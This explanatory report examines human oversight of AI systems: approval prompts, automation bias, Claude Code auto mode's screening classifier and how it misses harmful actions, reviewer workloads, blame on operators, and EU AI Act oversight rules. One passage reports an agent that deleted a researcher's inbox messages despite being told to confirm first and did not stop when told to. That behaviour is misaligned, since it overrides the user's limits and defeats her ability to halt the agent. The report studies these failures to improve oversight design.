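The second group's results matter for any system that refers doubtful actions to a person. People approved 46% of the unrequested actions even though the model had correctly referred all seven, so better detection would not have helped.

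### Automated screening

In Claude Code's auto mode, software can block an action without asking the user first. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that a second language model sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, because these might persuade it to allow something harmful. A quick check errs on the side of blocking, and a slower check re-examines the actions it flags.

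The quick check alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Adding the slower check reduced this to 0.4%, but raised the share of harmful actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%. These miss rates come from only 52 real cases, so the full system's true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the screening model had identified the danger but misclassified something in the session as the user's consent.

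In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. The testers refused only six of the 116 it missed, about 5%. If both had checked every command, together they would have caught 89.6%. A tester reviewing only the commands the software let through would therefore have added very little, although people might look more carefully if they saw only a few prompts.

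Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those using auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap.

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team plans. A few months earlier, Wang and colleagues had argued that human participation was indispensable because only users know what they want. The screening model's mistakes about consent support that argument. But a user who approves a dangerous command without reading it does not contribute that knowledge. On this evidence, people are more useful for setting goals and limits, and software is better at checking a long series of individual actions.

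### From gatekeeping to monitoring

Experienced users have moved away from approving every step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026) drew on millions of interactions with its agents. The Decoder reports that new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and that this share rises to more than 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Over the same range of experience, interruptions rose from about 5% to 9% of work steps. Anthropic interprets this to mean that new users rarely need to interrupt because they approve each step, whereas experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

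The rise in interruptions suggests that experienced users are still paying attention. It does not measure how much harm they prevent, because people also interrupt when they want to add information or have changed their minds. Part of the rise in automatic approval may reflect the product's settings. Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, and Anthropic notes, in a text republished by The Greek Courier, that people may have changed this setting as they got to know the product. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have trusted agents more from the beginning.

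In Baum and Laux's terms, these users have moved from acting as a gate to acting as a switch, so the agent carries on if their attention lapses. Monitoring replaces the problem of habituation with the older problems of staying vigilant and keeping track of what the machine is doing. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 69% of respondents said they interrupted or redirected agents at work, but 40% let them run with little active monitoring.

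Monitoring also requires a working stop control. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. A stop control should therefore cut off the agent's access without relying on the agent to obey, though a deletion can still finish before anyone has read about it.

A mixed arrangement looks more promising, in which people monitor reversible actions and are asked to approve the rest. Anthropic found that only 0.8% of agents' actions appeared irreversible. Asking about those alone would produce about one prompt in every 125 actions, few enough for someone to read. However, irreversible actions are hard to identify reliably, since a command's text may not reveal its effects.

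### Hospitals, power grids and aircraft

Nearly half of the agent activity in Anthropic's data was software work and little of it was in health care, so there is much less direct evidence about agents in safety-critical systems. Habituation probably carries over to these systems, because clinicians already override many drug safety alerts. The catch rates may not carry over, because a control-room operator has specialist training and much more at stake than a paid tester, but may also face longer shifts and rarer failures.

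An injected drug cannot be taken back the way deleted code can be restored from a backup. Checking or testing a physical action before it begins can still provide some of the benefits of reversibility. A hospital agent could draft a prescription for a pharmacist to check, and a grid agent could test a switching plan in a simulator. Once the drug enters the patient or the switch opens, the remaining protection has to come from limits on the dose or the equipment.

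Blocking an action is also less reliably safe outside software. When auto mode wrongly blocks a command, the agent usually finds another way and the user loses a little time. An aircraft cannot pause in mid-air while software searches for a safer option, and withholding insulin can be as dangerous as giving too much. Designers in these fields need to work out what happens after an action is blocked, and measure wrongly blocked actions as carefully as harmful ones that were allowed.

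Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions for high-stakes changes to live computer systems. This is reasonable when a screening system misses some harmful actions, but Anthropic's own testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands they saw. A hospital or grid company should measure how many dangerous commands its own reviewers catch before it follows this advice.

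## When is the job or the organisation the problem?

A hospital that measures how many of the AI's errors its reviewers catch may find that they miss most of them. Training or a better display won't help much if the reviewers don't have time to check. If a reviewer gets 60 cases an hour and a proper check takes three minutes, they can check at most 20, and only by skipping the other 40.

Many people would compromise by giving most cases a quick look. Suppose a quick look takes 30 seconds and catches 30% of the AI's errors, while a full check catches 90%. The reviewer has time for 12 full checks and 48 quick looks. If the errors are spread evenly across the cases, the reviewer catches 42% of the errors. Telling this person to be more thorough could reduce that share. If they gave each case a full check until the hour ran out, they would catch only 30%, because 40 of the 60 cases would get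 no check.

The next table shows what different people could do about it.

| Change | Who can make it | Cases fully checked | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 12 of 60 | 42% |
| Put notes and earlier scans on one screen, so that a full check takes 90 seconds | Interface designer | 30 of 60 | 60% |
| Halve the number of cases per hour | Employer | 18 of 30 | 66% |
| Add a score that puts 60% of the errors in the 12 cases that get a full check | AI developer | 12 of 60 | 66% |
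| Better screen and half the cases | Interface designer and employer | 30 of 30 | 90% |

An employer can also cancel out the benefit of a better design. If the hospital responds to the better screen by raising the target to 90 cases an hour, the reviewer can fully check only 15 of them, and the catch rate falls to 40%. The AI's errors are then slightly more likely to reach patients than they were with the old screen.

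### Time pressure in radiology

According to *Computed tomographic colonography*, radiologists may be able to read simple X-rays quickly with little loss of accuracy, but reading complex scans such as CT faster commonly does harm. *The ins and outs of errors in oncology imaging* cites an estimate that doubling the rate of examinations raises the risk of missing something by 25%. If that is a relative increase, a radiologist who used to miss four findings in 100 would now miss five. Some hospitals might accept the extra misses to shorten a waiting list, since patients also come to harm while they wait.

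The same article describes a survey of 35 radiologists in the south of France, 80% of whom read more than 20 CT scans in a four-hour shift. That leaves less than 12 minutes per scan, and other research it cites found that radiologists are interrupted every four to 12 minutes. Many scans will therefore include at least one interruption. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* separates causes of error in the radiologist, such as faulty reasoning, from causes in the workplace, such as staff shortages, poor lighting and constant repetition. An on-screen warning might help with faulty reasoning, but it can't make up for staff shortages.

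### Changing people or changing the system

Chater and Loewenstein (2023) make a general version of this objection in *The i-frame and the s-frame*. Both are behavioural scientists who spent much of their careers designing the kind of individual-level intervention they now criticise. Such interventions help people do better within the existing rules, while system-level ones change the rules or institutions. When someone reviews an AI's output, a prompt to look again is an individual-level intervention, and a limit on cases per hour is a system-level one. The boundary isn't always clear, because a default that nobody notices works much like a rule.

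Part of Chater and Loewenstein's case is that individual-level interventions achieve little, as the trials from the two US nudge units suggest. But even an intervention that changes behaviour may not change the outcome. More than 85% of Swiss households stayed on a more expensive green electricity tariff when it was their default. Chater and Loewenstein argue that this mostly moved existing green power from one customer to another. Similarly, an alert may persuade every radiologist to open flagged scans first, but it adds no reading time, so radiologists may spend less time on the unflagged scans.

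Small remedies may displace large ones. In experiments by David Hagmann and colleagues, people supported a carbon tax less once they learned that a green-energy nudge was possible. Telling them how little the nudge would achieve increased their support. Loewenstein and Chater (2026) argue in *It's on You* that companies have helped persuade the public that individuals are to blame for society's problems. An employer has a similar motive to offer a training module on automation bias instead of hiring more reviewers.

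The evidence for displacement comes mostly from energy and climate policy, so it does not show that hospitals buy prompts instead of hiring staff. Chater and Loewenstein also accept that many system-level policies fail or backfire. For example, a limit on cases per hour could push the excess cases onto a night shift with fewer staff.

Human factors specialists reached a related position much earlier. In 1947 Paul Fitts and his colleague Jones studied errors in wartime cockpits and found that pilots mixed up the throttle and propeller controls because their positions varied between aircraft. In *Punishing People or Learning from Failure?*, Dekker takes from their work the principle that an investigation should treat human error as its starting point, and extends it from the cockpit to the organisation. The Civil Aviation Authority of New Zealand now gives investigators the same advice in *Perspective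 taking*, and asks them to work out what the person could see at the time.

Dekker's main example is ValuJet flight 592, which crashed near Miami after oxygen generators caught fire in its hold. Prosecutors charged mechanics at a maintenance contractor who had not fitted safety caps to the generators. Their instructions required a cap on any generator that was not "expended", meaning used up. But the mechanics were removing generators because they had "expired", and an expired generator could still fire. Better training might have cleared up the wording, but the mechanics would still have had no caps to fit, because there were none in Miami.

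### Can behavioural methods study organisations?

Behavioural scientists can reply that their methods aren't limited to individuals. Connolly, Loewenstein and Chater (2024), in *An s-frame agenda for behavioral public policy research*, want researchers to help design rules that work for people as they are, and to use computer simulations and comparisons between places where they can't run an experiment. They also point out that people adapt to new rules faster than they expect to. In one laboratory market, participants opposed a congestion charge until they had experienced it. A hospital that surveys its staff about a limit on caseloads should therefore ask again after a trial period.

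Researchers can sometimes randomise a rule as well. The OECD's *Overview and guidance for policy makers* describes a trial in Indian schools that tied teachers' pay to their attendance, which students recorded with time-stamped photographs. Attendance was 78% in those schools and 58% in the others. A hospital group could randomly assign departments different caseloads and compare their catch rates, although the estimate would be rough with only a few departments.

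The OECD's project on safety culture, an organisation's shared values and habits around safety, shows how easily work on organisational problems shifts back to individuals. The project cites a study in which a poor safety culture contributed to 12 of 15 major petrochemical accidents. The OECD then ran online experiments with energy regulators in Canada, Ireland, Mexico and Oman on the effects of feedback, social norms and who delivers a safety message. These experiments can show how staff respond to a message, but they don't change staffing or production targets.

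### The SMART model of work design

Oversight can be a bad job to have, even when there is enough time to do it. Psychologists who study work design look at how a job's tasks, relationships and responsibilities affect the person doing it. Sharon Parker and Caroline Knight drew on decades of this research to develop the SMART model, which lists five characteristics of good work.

| Characteristic | What it means in oversight | Sign that it is missing |
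|---|---|---|
| Stimulating | Varied skills and a worthwhile purpose | The reviewer makes the same correction all day |
| Mastery | Understanding the AI and one's role, and getting feedback | Nobody tells the reviewer whether a correction was right |
| Autonomous | Some choice over how and when to check | The software sets both the order and the pace |
| Relational | Contact with colleagues and the people affected | The reviewer works alone on anonymous cases |
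| Tolerable | A manageable workload and a clear division of work with the AI | The queue grows faster than anyone can check it |

These characteristics matter for safety as well as job satisfaction, because effective oversight requires self-control and the right intentions, and a tedious job that seems pointless can undermine both.

Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, applied the model to oversight after running workshops with 12 people who had experience of grading. An AI had graded 82 student answers, and each participant had 20 minutes to check them, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Most began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their grades with the AI's, which they found inefficient and frustrating. On reflection, they preferred to check selected answers, such as those with full marks or none, where they expected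 the AI to do worse.

The participants then designed their own interfaces on paper. Two of the four groups left out the "accept" button for individual answers, because it would tempt people to regrade everything. All four added ways to sort or group the answers. One group wanted a "Board of Shame" for sharing strange answers with other graders, which would also give them a reason to discuss unusual cases.

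Faas and colleagues combined these ideas with SMART to produce 12 design considerations, which they expect to apply in fields such as medicine. They did not test this in the workshops, or measure whether the paper designs would help people catch more errors. Checking only extreme marks is risky unless the AI's errors are concentrated there. Some of the frustration may have come from the time limit, which made a full check impossible, rather than from oversight itself.

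### Eight tutors and an AI assistant

A later and longer study by Faas and colleagues followed people doing oversight as part of their normal job. Eight university tutors spent three months reviewing anonymised chats between 159 statistics students and an AI learning assistant. The students had 2,493 interactions with the assistant, far too many for the tutors to review as they happened. Each tutor had to give feedback on at least five conversations a week, alongside teaching and marking.

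The tutors had plenty of freedom and found the workload manageable, but after six weeks they described the task as boring and repetitive. Seven of the eight were unsure whether their feedback had any effect. The lecturer wanted to check its quality before using it, and none of it had yet reached the assistant.

In week 9 the researchers changed the interface and, once, the assistant itself.

| Change | What happened |
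|---|---|
| Filter for choosing which chats to review | Tutors could focus on more interesting chats, and seven valued the control |
| Page for sharing chats with other tutors | It created a sense of community |
| Inbox with comments on their feedback | Welcome, but one tutor wanted comments more often |
| Button to save a chat for later | One tutor used it to collect chats to discuss with colleagues |
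| Messages to students | Some tutors used them to correct problems directly, but students couldn't reply |
| New instructions for the assistant, based on the tutors' feedback | The purpose of the work became clearer, but tutors wanted to see continuing effects |

By the end, all eight tutors still asked whether their work made a difference. A progress bar or a thank-you message could have made them feel more effective without changing how effective they were. To fix the underlying problem, whoever runs the assistant has to act on the feedback regularly and tell the tutors what changed.

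The tutors also lacked a shared standard for what the assistant should do. One noticed that they had judged similar behaviour in opposite ways in different chats. An interface can display a standard or show where tutors disagree, but, as Faas and colleagues argue, someone in charge has to decide what the standard is. In a hospital, that might mean deciding how small a possible bleed must be before a radiologist can leave it out of the report.

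A study of eight people can show that a problem can occur and that a particular set of interface changes did not solve it, but not how common the problem is. The tutors had only about three weeks with the new features, which all arrived together near the end of a busy term, and no comparison group kept the old interface. Tutors praised the sharing page, but in the questionnaires all but one rated the task as no more sociable than before, or less so. The researchers suggest that the page may have made them more aware of the contact they lacked.

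A bad answer from the assistant could confuse a student but was unlikely to injure anyone. A missed bleed can kill, which may make radiologists' work more meaningful or more stressful. The study also did not measure how many of the assistant's errors the tutors caught, so it can't show that a better job leads to safer oversight. Its most transferable finding is probably that people lose interest in making corrections that seem to have no effect. A hospital could check for this by asking its radiologists what happened the last time they reported a software error.

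### Moral crumple zones

A person with little control over a system can still take the blame when it fails. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology's reputation, at the expense of the nearest human operator.

Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse.

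The managers' decisions had also contributed to the accident. A clogged pipe that helped start it had caused trouble for weeks, but they had kept the reactor running. They had also told workers to test valves in a way that saved time and money. Yet less than two weeks after the accident, the Los Angeles Times blamed it mainly on human error in a front-page headline. The presidential commission criticised the plant's management and control room, but also wrote that without human failures the accident would have been a minor incident.

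Rules can also shift blame onto the operator. Elish notes that US regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for an aircraft, while an autopilot meets its certification standard if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the pilot gets that time but cannot make sense of the situation, as happened on Air France flight 447, the autopilot has still met its standard, so officially only the pilot has failed.

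Operators do not always get the blame. In the 1980s, a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses because of a software error, while its display indicated to the technician that it had delivered no dose. Newspapers blamed the computer. Elish points out that the technicians could not have known about the fault, and that the accidents became public only after months of inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer.

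These few well-known accidents do not show how often operators take blame that belongs elsewhere, and Elish is writing about public perceptions of blame, mainly in the US, rather than legal liability. Operators with limited control can still be partly responsible. Uber's operator in Tempe, for example, was watching a television show, although the company's poor supervision made that easier.

A fairer test is whether a careful person in the same job could have prevented the harm. The reviewer signs 60 reports an hour but can fully check only 12. If an error in one of the other 48 harms a patient, the hospital's records will contain the reviewer's signature and possibly nothing about the schedule. If the hospital recorded the caseload and the time available with each approval, an investigator could see whether it had given the reviewer enough time for a proper check.

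### Authority to stop and freedom to speak up

Reviewers also need to be able to slow down or stop when something looks wrong. Gaube and colleagues note that the consequences of delay can make an intervention less feasible, and warn about productivity targets that reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly. A radiologist may be allowed to pause the software but avoid doing so because the queue would grow and their productivity figures would fall.

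Dekker describes the "no fault go-around policy" at many airlines, which lets a pilot break off a landing without facing awkward questions. A hospital could similarly let any radiologist switch to reading without the software, and suspend the hourly target while they do. Suspending the target is essential, because otherwise the radiologist would be penalised for a precaution the hospital wants them to take.

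Dekker argues that fear of punishment stops people from reporting problems and that an organisation cannot punish and learn at the same time. The second claim seems too strong, because an airline can discipline a pilot who flies drunk and still protect one who reports an honest mistake. But staff need to know in advance which kind of case will be punished, or they will keep quiet about both.

A lack of reports is therefore hard to interpret. At the miss rate Chavoshi and colleagues found, a department with 4,000 head scans a month should expect its software to miss about 48 bleeds. If radiologists report none of these as software errors, they may be overlooking the bleeds or correcting the software's errors without telling anyone. Seeded errors can help the hospital find out which is happening. Radiologists who catch most of the seeded errors but report almost no real ones probably don't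 need a better display. The hospital should find out whether reporting takes too long, gets people into trouble or has never changed anything.

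## What must designers prove to regulators?

A hospital can decide how many of its software's errors may get past its radiologists, but the law also sets conditions for human oversight of many AI systems. Some rules require that a person oversee the system and have certain tools, such as a stop button. Others require evidence that people can do the job with the equipment they will have. A designer can often satisfy the first kind of rule with a drawing of the interface and a job description, but the second kind usually requires someone to watch people try the job.

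### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024. Its oversight rules apply to "high-risk" AI systems, which include many medical devices, safety components in electricity supply, and software for hiring and credit scoring. The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. For head-scan software, the provider is the supplier and the deployer is the hospital.

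Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them. Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse. The provider can build safeguards into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts checking compliance against a list with measuring what overseers actually do. The table applies both methods to the abilities that Article 14 requires.

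| What the overseer must be able to do | Possible checklist item | Possible behavioural test |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits and notice malfunctions | The overseer has had training | How soon they notice a fall in accuracy |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Someone has told them about it | How often they accept wrong outputs that they would have rejected alone |
| Interpret outputs correctly | The manual explains the scores | Whether they know what an unflagged scan means |
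| Disregard, override or reverse an output | The screen has an override button | Catch rate and false override rate at a normal workload |
| Stop the system safely | The system has a stop button | How long stopping takes, and whether the system ends in a safe state |

A hospital could satisfy every item in the middle column while its radiologists missed most of the software's errors. The word "effectively" in Article 14 suggests that this would not be enough, but the article doesn't specify what share of errors people must catch or how to test this.

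Deployers have fewer duties. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support (European Commission, *Article 26*). "Support" could reasonably include enough time to check each case, but the article does not limit anyone's caseload, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own resources (quoted more fully in activeMind.legal, *Article 26*).

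The Act is more specific about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. An inspector can easily check whether two people signed, but a second signature does not mean that the second person would catch an error. Adding a partner did not reduce errors in Skitka's flight simulator study.

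### New dates and missing standards

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but that July an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, they will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses listed in the Act itself, such as employment and critical infrastructure. For AI in products already covered by their own EU safety laws, the date is August 2, 2028. The National Law Review includes medical devices in this later group, so most suppliers of head-scan software have until August 2028.

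The Act instead leaves aircraft and cars mainly to their own sectors' laws. The amendment extended this approach to machinery. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* requires the Commission to write the high-risk requirements into machinery law, to apply by August 2, 2028.

One reason for the delay was a lack of harmonised standards, which turn the Act's requirements into technical specifications. Regulators presume that a system complies with the law if it meets the relevant standards. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed their April 2025 deadline and then a revised one. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

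The standard on human oversight is a draft. Germany's standards body, DIN, opened its edition, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), for public comment from August to October 2026. The draft covers continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert and review after the event, with clauses on reaction time and overload. Two more clauses, one on awareness of automation bias and one on testing for it, together take up less than a page. The testing clause goes beyond Article 14, which mentions only awareness. The clause's value will depend on whether providers have to measure errors with real users. Until the standards are ready, companies can use advice such as the oversight guideline from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025).

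### Why awareness is a weak duty

Automation bias is the only cognitive bias that the EU AI Act names. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that no earlier EU law explicitly mentioned one, and they found little in the Act's history to explain the choice. Their main objection is that the Act mentions automation bias only in the provider's duties, although the provider controls only some of its causes. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, but the deployer controls the workload, the training and much of the working environment.

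A supplier might therefore add a paragraph about automation bias to its manual while the hospital sets a pace too fast for anyone to check the scans properly. The radiologists would know about the bias but be no better protected from it. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the Act's requirement for trained and supported overseers should also oblige deployers to address the causes of the bias that they control. This reading is sensible, but courts cannot settle it until the duties apply.

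The focus on one bias could also lead designers to overcorrect. A provider worried about over-reliance might attach warnings to every output, which would lead people to reject more correct advice. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have preferred this kind of error because it leaves decisions to people. That preference is harder to defend in a hospital, where a patient can die if staff reject a correct alert.

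A provider can exempt a system on the Act's list of high-risk uses from the oversight duties if it judges that the system poses no significant risk. One ground is that the system is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper review. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that people may still over-rely on such a system, and no authority has to check the provider's judgement before the system goes on sale.

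### Proving automation bias in court

Awareness is a state of mind, so an inspector cannot observe it directly. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that if automation bias occurs, that could itself be evidence that a company failed to make oversight effective. But a judge can rarely tell from one bad decision whether automation bias caused it, because the person might have made the same mistake without the machine's advice. In the trial of Spanish family doctors, many who worked without the assistant's advice made the same mistakes as the assistant. Doctors who saw the advice matched its mistakes more often, but even if the advice caused that whole difference, it would explain only about three in ten of their matching mistakes.

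Recreating the situation in an experiment would usually be too slow and expensive for a court case. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the instructions, the working conditions and the time stamps on decisions. Approvals two seconds apart would be useful evidence even if nobody could prove what the reviewer was thinking.

To prove automation bias, experts also need to know what the right decision was. Suppose a hiring tool selects 30% of female candidates and 40% of male ones, and its provider defines fairness as a selection rate of at least 80% of the highest group's. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the result fails the provider's test, but an employer might still consider it fair, and a court might apply a different test. Automation bias should be easier to prove in radiology, where a later scan can often confirm whether there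 was a bleed.

In a data protection case about SCHUFA, a German company that produces credit scores, the EU's highest court has already looked beyond a person's formal role. It ruled that a score can count as an automated decision if the lender's final decision depends decisively on it, even when an employee has the power to decide otherwise. A judge who took the same approach to Article 14 would want to know whether overseers are allowed to change an output and how often they do.

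### Should standards set the methods?

The Act covers systems ranging from exam marking to power grids, so a single method of preventing automation bias would not suit them all. Legislators also rarely amend laws to keep up with new research. Laux and Ruschemeier would therefore leave the methods to standards, with a clause that obliges companies to follow the latest research on how people work with AI. The clause would also cover other biases and ideally bind deployers as well as providers. They suggest that testing every oversight arrangement could be the "gold standard" but doubt that lawmakers would accept the cost. Their cheaper alternative is a checklist of causes and remedies that psychologists have verified.

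Standards would also give companies more certainty. Langer and colleagues warn that, without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and a company could justify its choice afterwards. Small businesses may instead avoid a useful system because they cannot afford a compliance department to tell them whether their oversight is good enough.

Laux and Ruschemeier acknowledge that industry interests may capture the process for writing standards. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary fast track in which a draft can skip the formal vote after a positive public consultation. The drafters then deal with comments in the next version, so a flaw that a psychologist spots in the bias test could survive into the first edition. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency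 around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports a November 2026 call for more openness about the process.

Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and adding an experiment if the result is unclear. For safety-critical systems, an experiment seems the better default, because a checklist can give a clear result even when the oversight does not work. The provider would run one unless it could show that an earlier experiment covered the same task, users and working conditions.

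### Three sectors that ask for behavioural evidence

Regulators of aircraft, medical devices and nuclear plants already ask for evidence about how people perform.

| | Flight decks (25.1302) | US medical devices (FDA guidance) | US nuclear control rooms (NUREG-0711) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Qualified pilots with training on the equipment | Usually at least 15 people from each group of intended users | Operating crews who did not help design the control room |
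| Tasks | Everything the crew has to do with the equipment | Every task in which a mistake could cause serious harm | A sample of normal operations, equipment faults and accidents |
| What counts as failure | The crew cannot do a task safely, or the design gives too little help with foreseeable errors | Mistakes that could cause serious harm and that a better design could reduce | The crew or plant misses a limit that the applicant set in advance |

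Europe added rule 25.1302 to its certification standards for large aeroplanes in 2007, and the US adopted its version in 2013. Manufacturers must show that trained pilots can safely use each piece of equipment, by itself and in combination with other systems. Combinations matter because one failure can set off several alerts, as it did on the 737 MAX. The equipment must also behave predictably and allow the crew to intervene. Manufacturers can support their case with analysis or with similarity to an earlier design, so they do not always run an experiment with pilots.

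The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has issued guidance on AI, described in *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, that sorts systems into six categories, from decision support to systems in which people cannot intervene. One important distinction is between an AI that completes tasks at the pilot's request and one that can take the initiative and negotiate with the crew. Today's cockpits have nothing like the second kind, so designers would have a weak case if they sought approval by citing its similarity to an earlier design. In November 2025 EASA proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which also cover human factors.

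The FDA's 2016 guidance on human factors describes a validation test of the finished device with realistic conditions and training. Observers record mistakes and near misses, then interview the participants about the causes. The FDA does not set a maximum number of mistakes. If a redesign could reduce a serious risk, the manufacturer should make the change and test again. Fifteen people are enough to reveal many design problems, but if none of them makes a particular mistake, its true rate could still be as high as about 18%.

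The choice of tasks is especially important for head-scan software. If the manufacturer tests only whether radiologists can open a flagged scan and read the overlay, the device could pass without any of them seeing a wrong output. In 2021 the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts advised developers to focus on how well the person and the AI perform together. In January 2025 the FDA issued draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, which includes recommendations on usability. Requiring manufacturers to include the software's known misses among the test cases would turn this general advice into a test of how well radiologists oversee the software.

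US Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff use a guide, NUREG-0711, to review the whole human factors process behind a control room, including task analysis, staffing, procedures and training. Crews then work through scenarios in a realistic simulator, where they might have a time limit for completing an action that prevents damage to the reactor. If a crew exceeds the limit, the applicant has to find the cause and correct the problem. Measures of workload and situation awareness help explain the result.

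This is closer to a test of oversight than the other two, because the crew has to notice faults and manage the plant together. The applicant also has to plan how it will monitor performance once the plant is running. But crews in a simulator expect something to go wrong, which probably makes them more alert than on an ordinary night shift. The guide's third revision dates from 2012, so reviewers have to work out for themselves how to examine an AI that gives plausible but wrong advice.

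### Can an oversight rule make things worse?

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies and argues that people generally cannot provide the oversight these policies call for, and that the policies do further harm by making flawed algorithms seem acceptable. Officials can answer criticism by pointing to the human who makes the final decision. If something goes wrong, the agency and the supplier can blame that person, who becomes what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

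In 2016, for example, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider scores from COMPAS, software that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending, provided the score did not determine the sentence. It also required written warnings about the software's limitations. The court thus relied on judges' discretion and awareness to protect defendants, without evidence that the warnings would change how judges used the scores.

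Green proposes that an agency first justify using an algorithm at all and provide empirical evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The agency could then go ahead only after public review and democratic approval. Public approval suits a welfare office better than an aircraft manufacturer, but the demand for evidence is easy to apply to safety-critical systems and resembles what nuclear regulators already ask for.

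The experiments on automation bias support Green's doubts about human performance, but some reviewers catch many errors, so the doubts do not apply equally to every job. The claim about legitimacy is harder to test because nobody can observe whether an agency would have rejected an algorithm if it had been unable to promise human oversight. Even without accepting that claim, a regulator has reason to ask for proof, since an untested safeguard may fail whatever the agency's motives.

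Requiring proof can also do harm if it keeps out a system that would have helped. Radiologists miss bleeds without software too, and patients face that risk while a supplier runs its trials. A fair test would therefore compare the proposed arrangement with current practice instead of expecting reviewers to catch everything.

The trial might also show that the AI does better without a routine reviewer. Even then, Article 14 would require someone to be able to oversee the system. The draft standard may allow other arrangements, since it covers review after the event and situations where real-time intervention is not technically feasible. A provider might be able to comply with regular audits and a reliable way to suspend the system, if regulators accept them as effective.

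### The cost of proof and the pace of updates

Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act already demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the Digital Omnibus allowed more time without fixing this. Behavioural tests would add to the burden. Langer and colleagues support empirical evidence, but they point out that gathering it takes specialist skills, that results may not transfer between settings, and that nobody has settled whether a new software version or a change of staff should require another test.

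Testing is far more practical for a supplier than for a single hospital. Suppose 15 radiologists each read 200 scans at three minutes a scan. One test takes 150 hours of their time, and repeating it for monthly updates takes 1,800 hours a year, about the working year of one full-time radiologist. No hospital would do this for a single tool. A supplier with 200 hospital customers could spread the work across them, which comes to nine hours per hospital per year.

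Most updates should not need the full test. If a new version only loads images faster, a technical check may be enough, but if it changes which bleeds the software misses, the supplier should test radiologists again. The FDA's predetermined change control plans could accommodate this distinction. In such a plan, a manufacturer describes future changes and how it will test them, and can then make those changes without a new application. The FDA finalised its guidance on these plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024. A plan could specify which changes in the software's errors would require another test with radiologists.

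A supplier's test cannot cover every hospital's working conditions. If a hospital raises its target from 60 scans an hour to 90, the change may weaken oversight more than a software update would, but the supplier may never hear about it. Regulators could require deployers to report, before and after such a change, what share of deliberately inserted errors staff catch, just as they require suppliers to document a new version.
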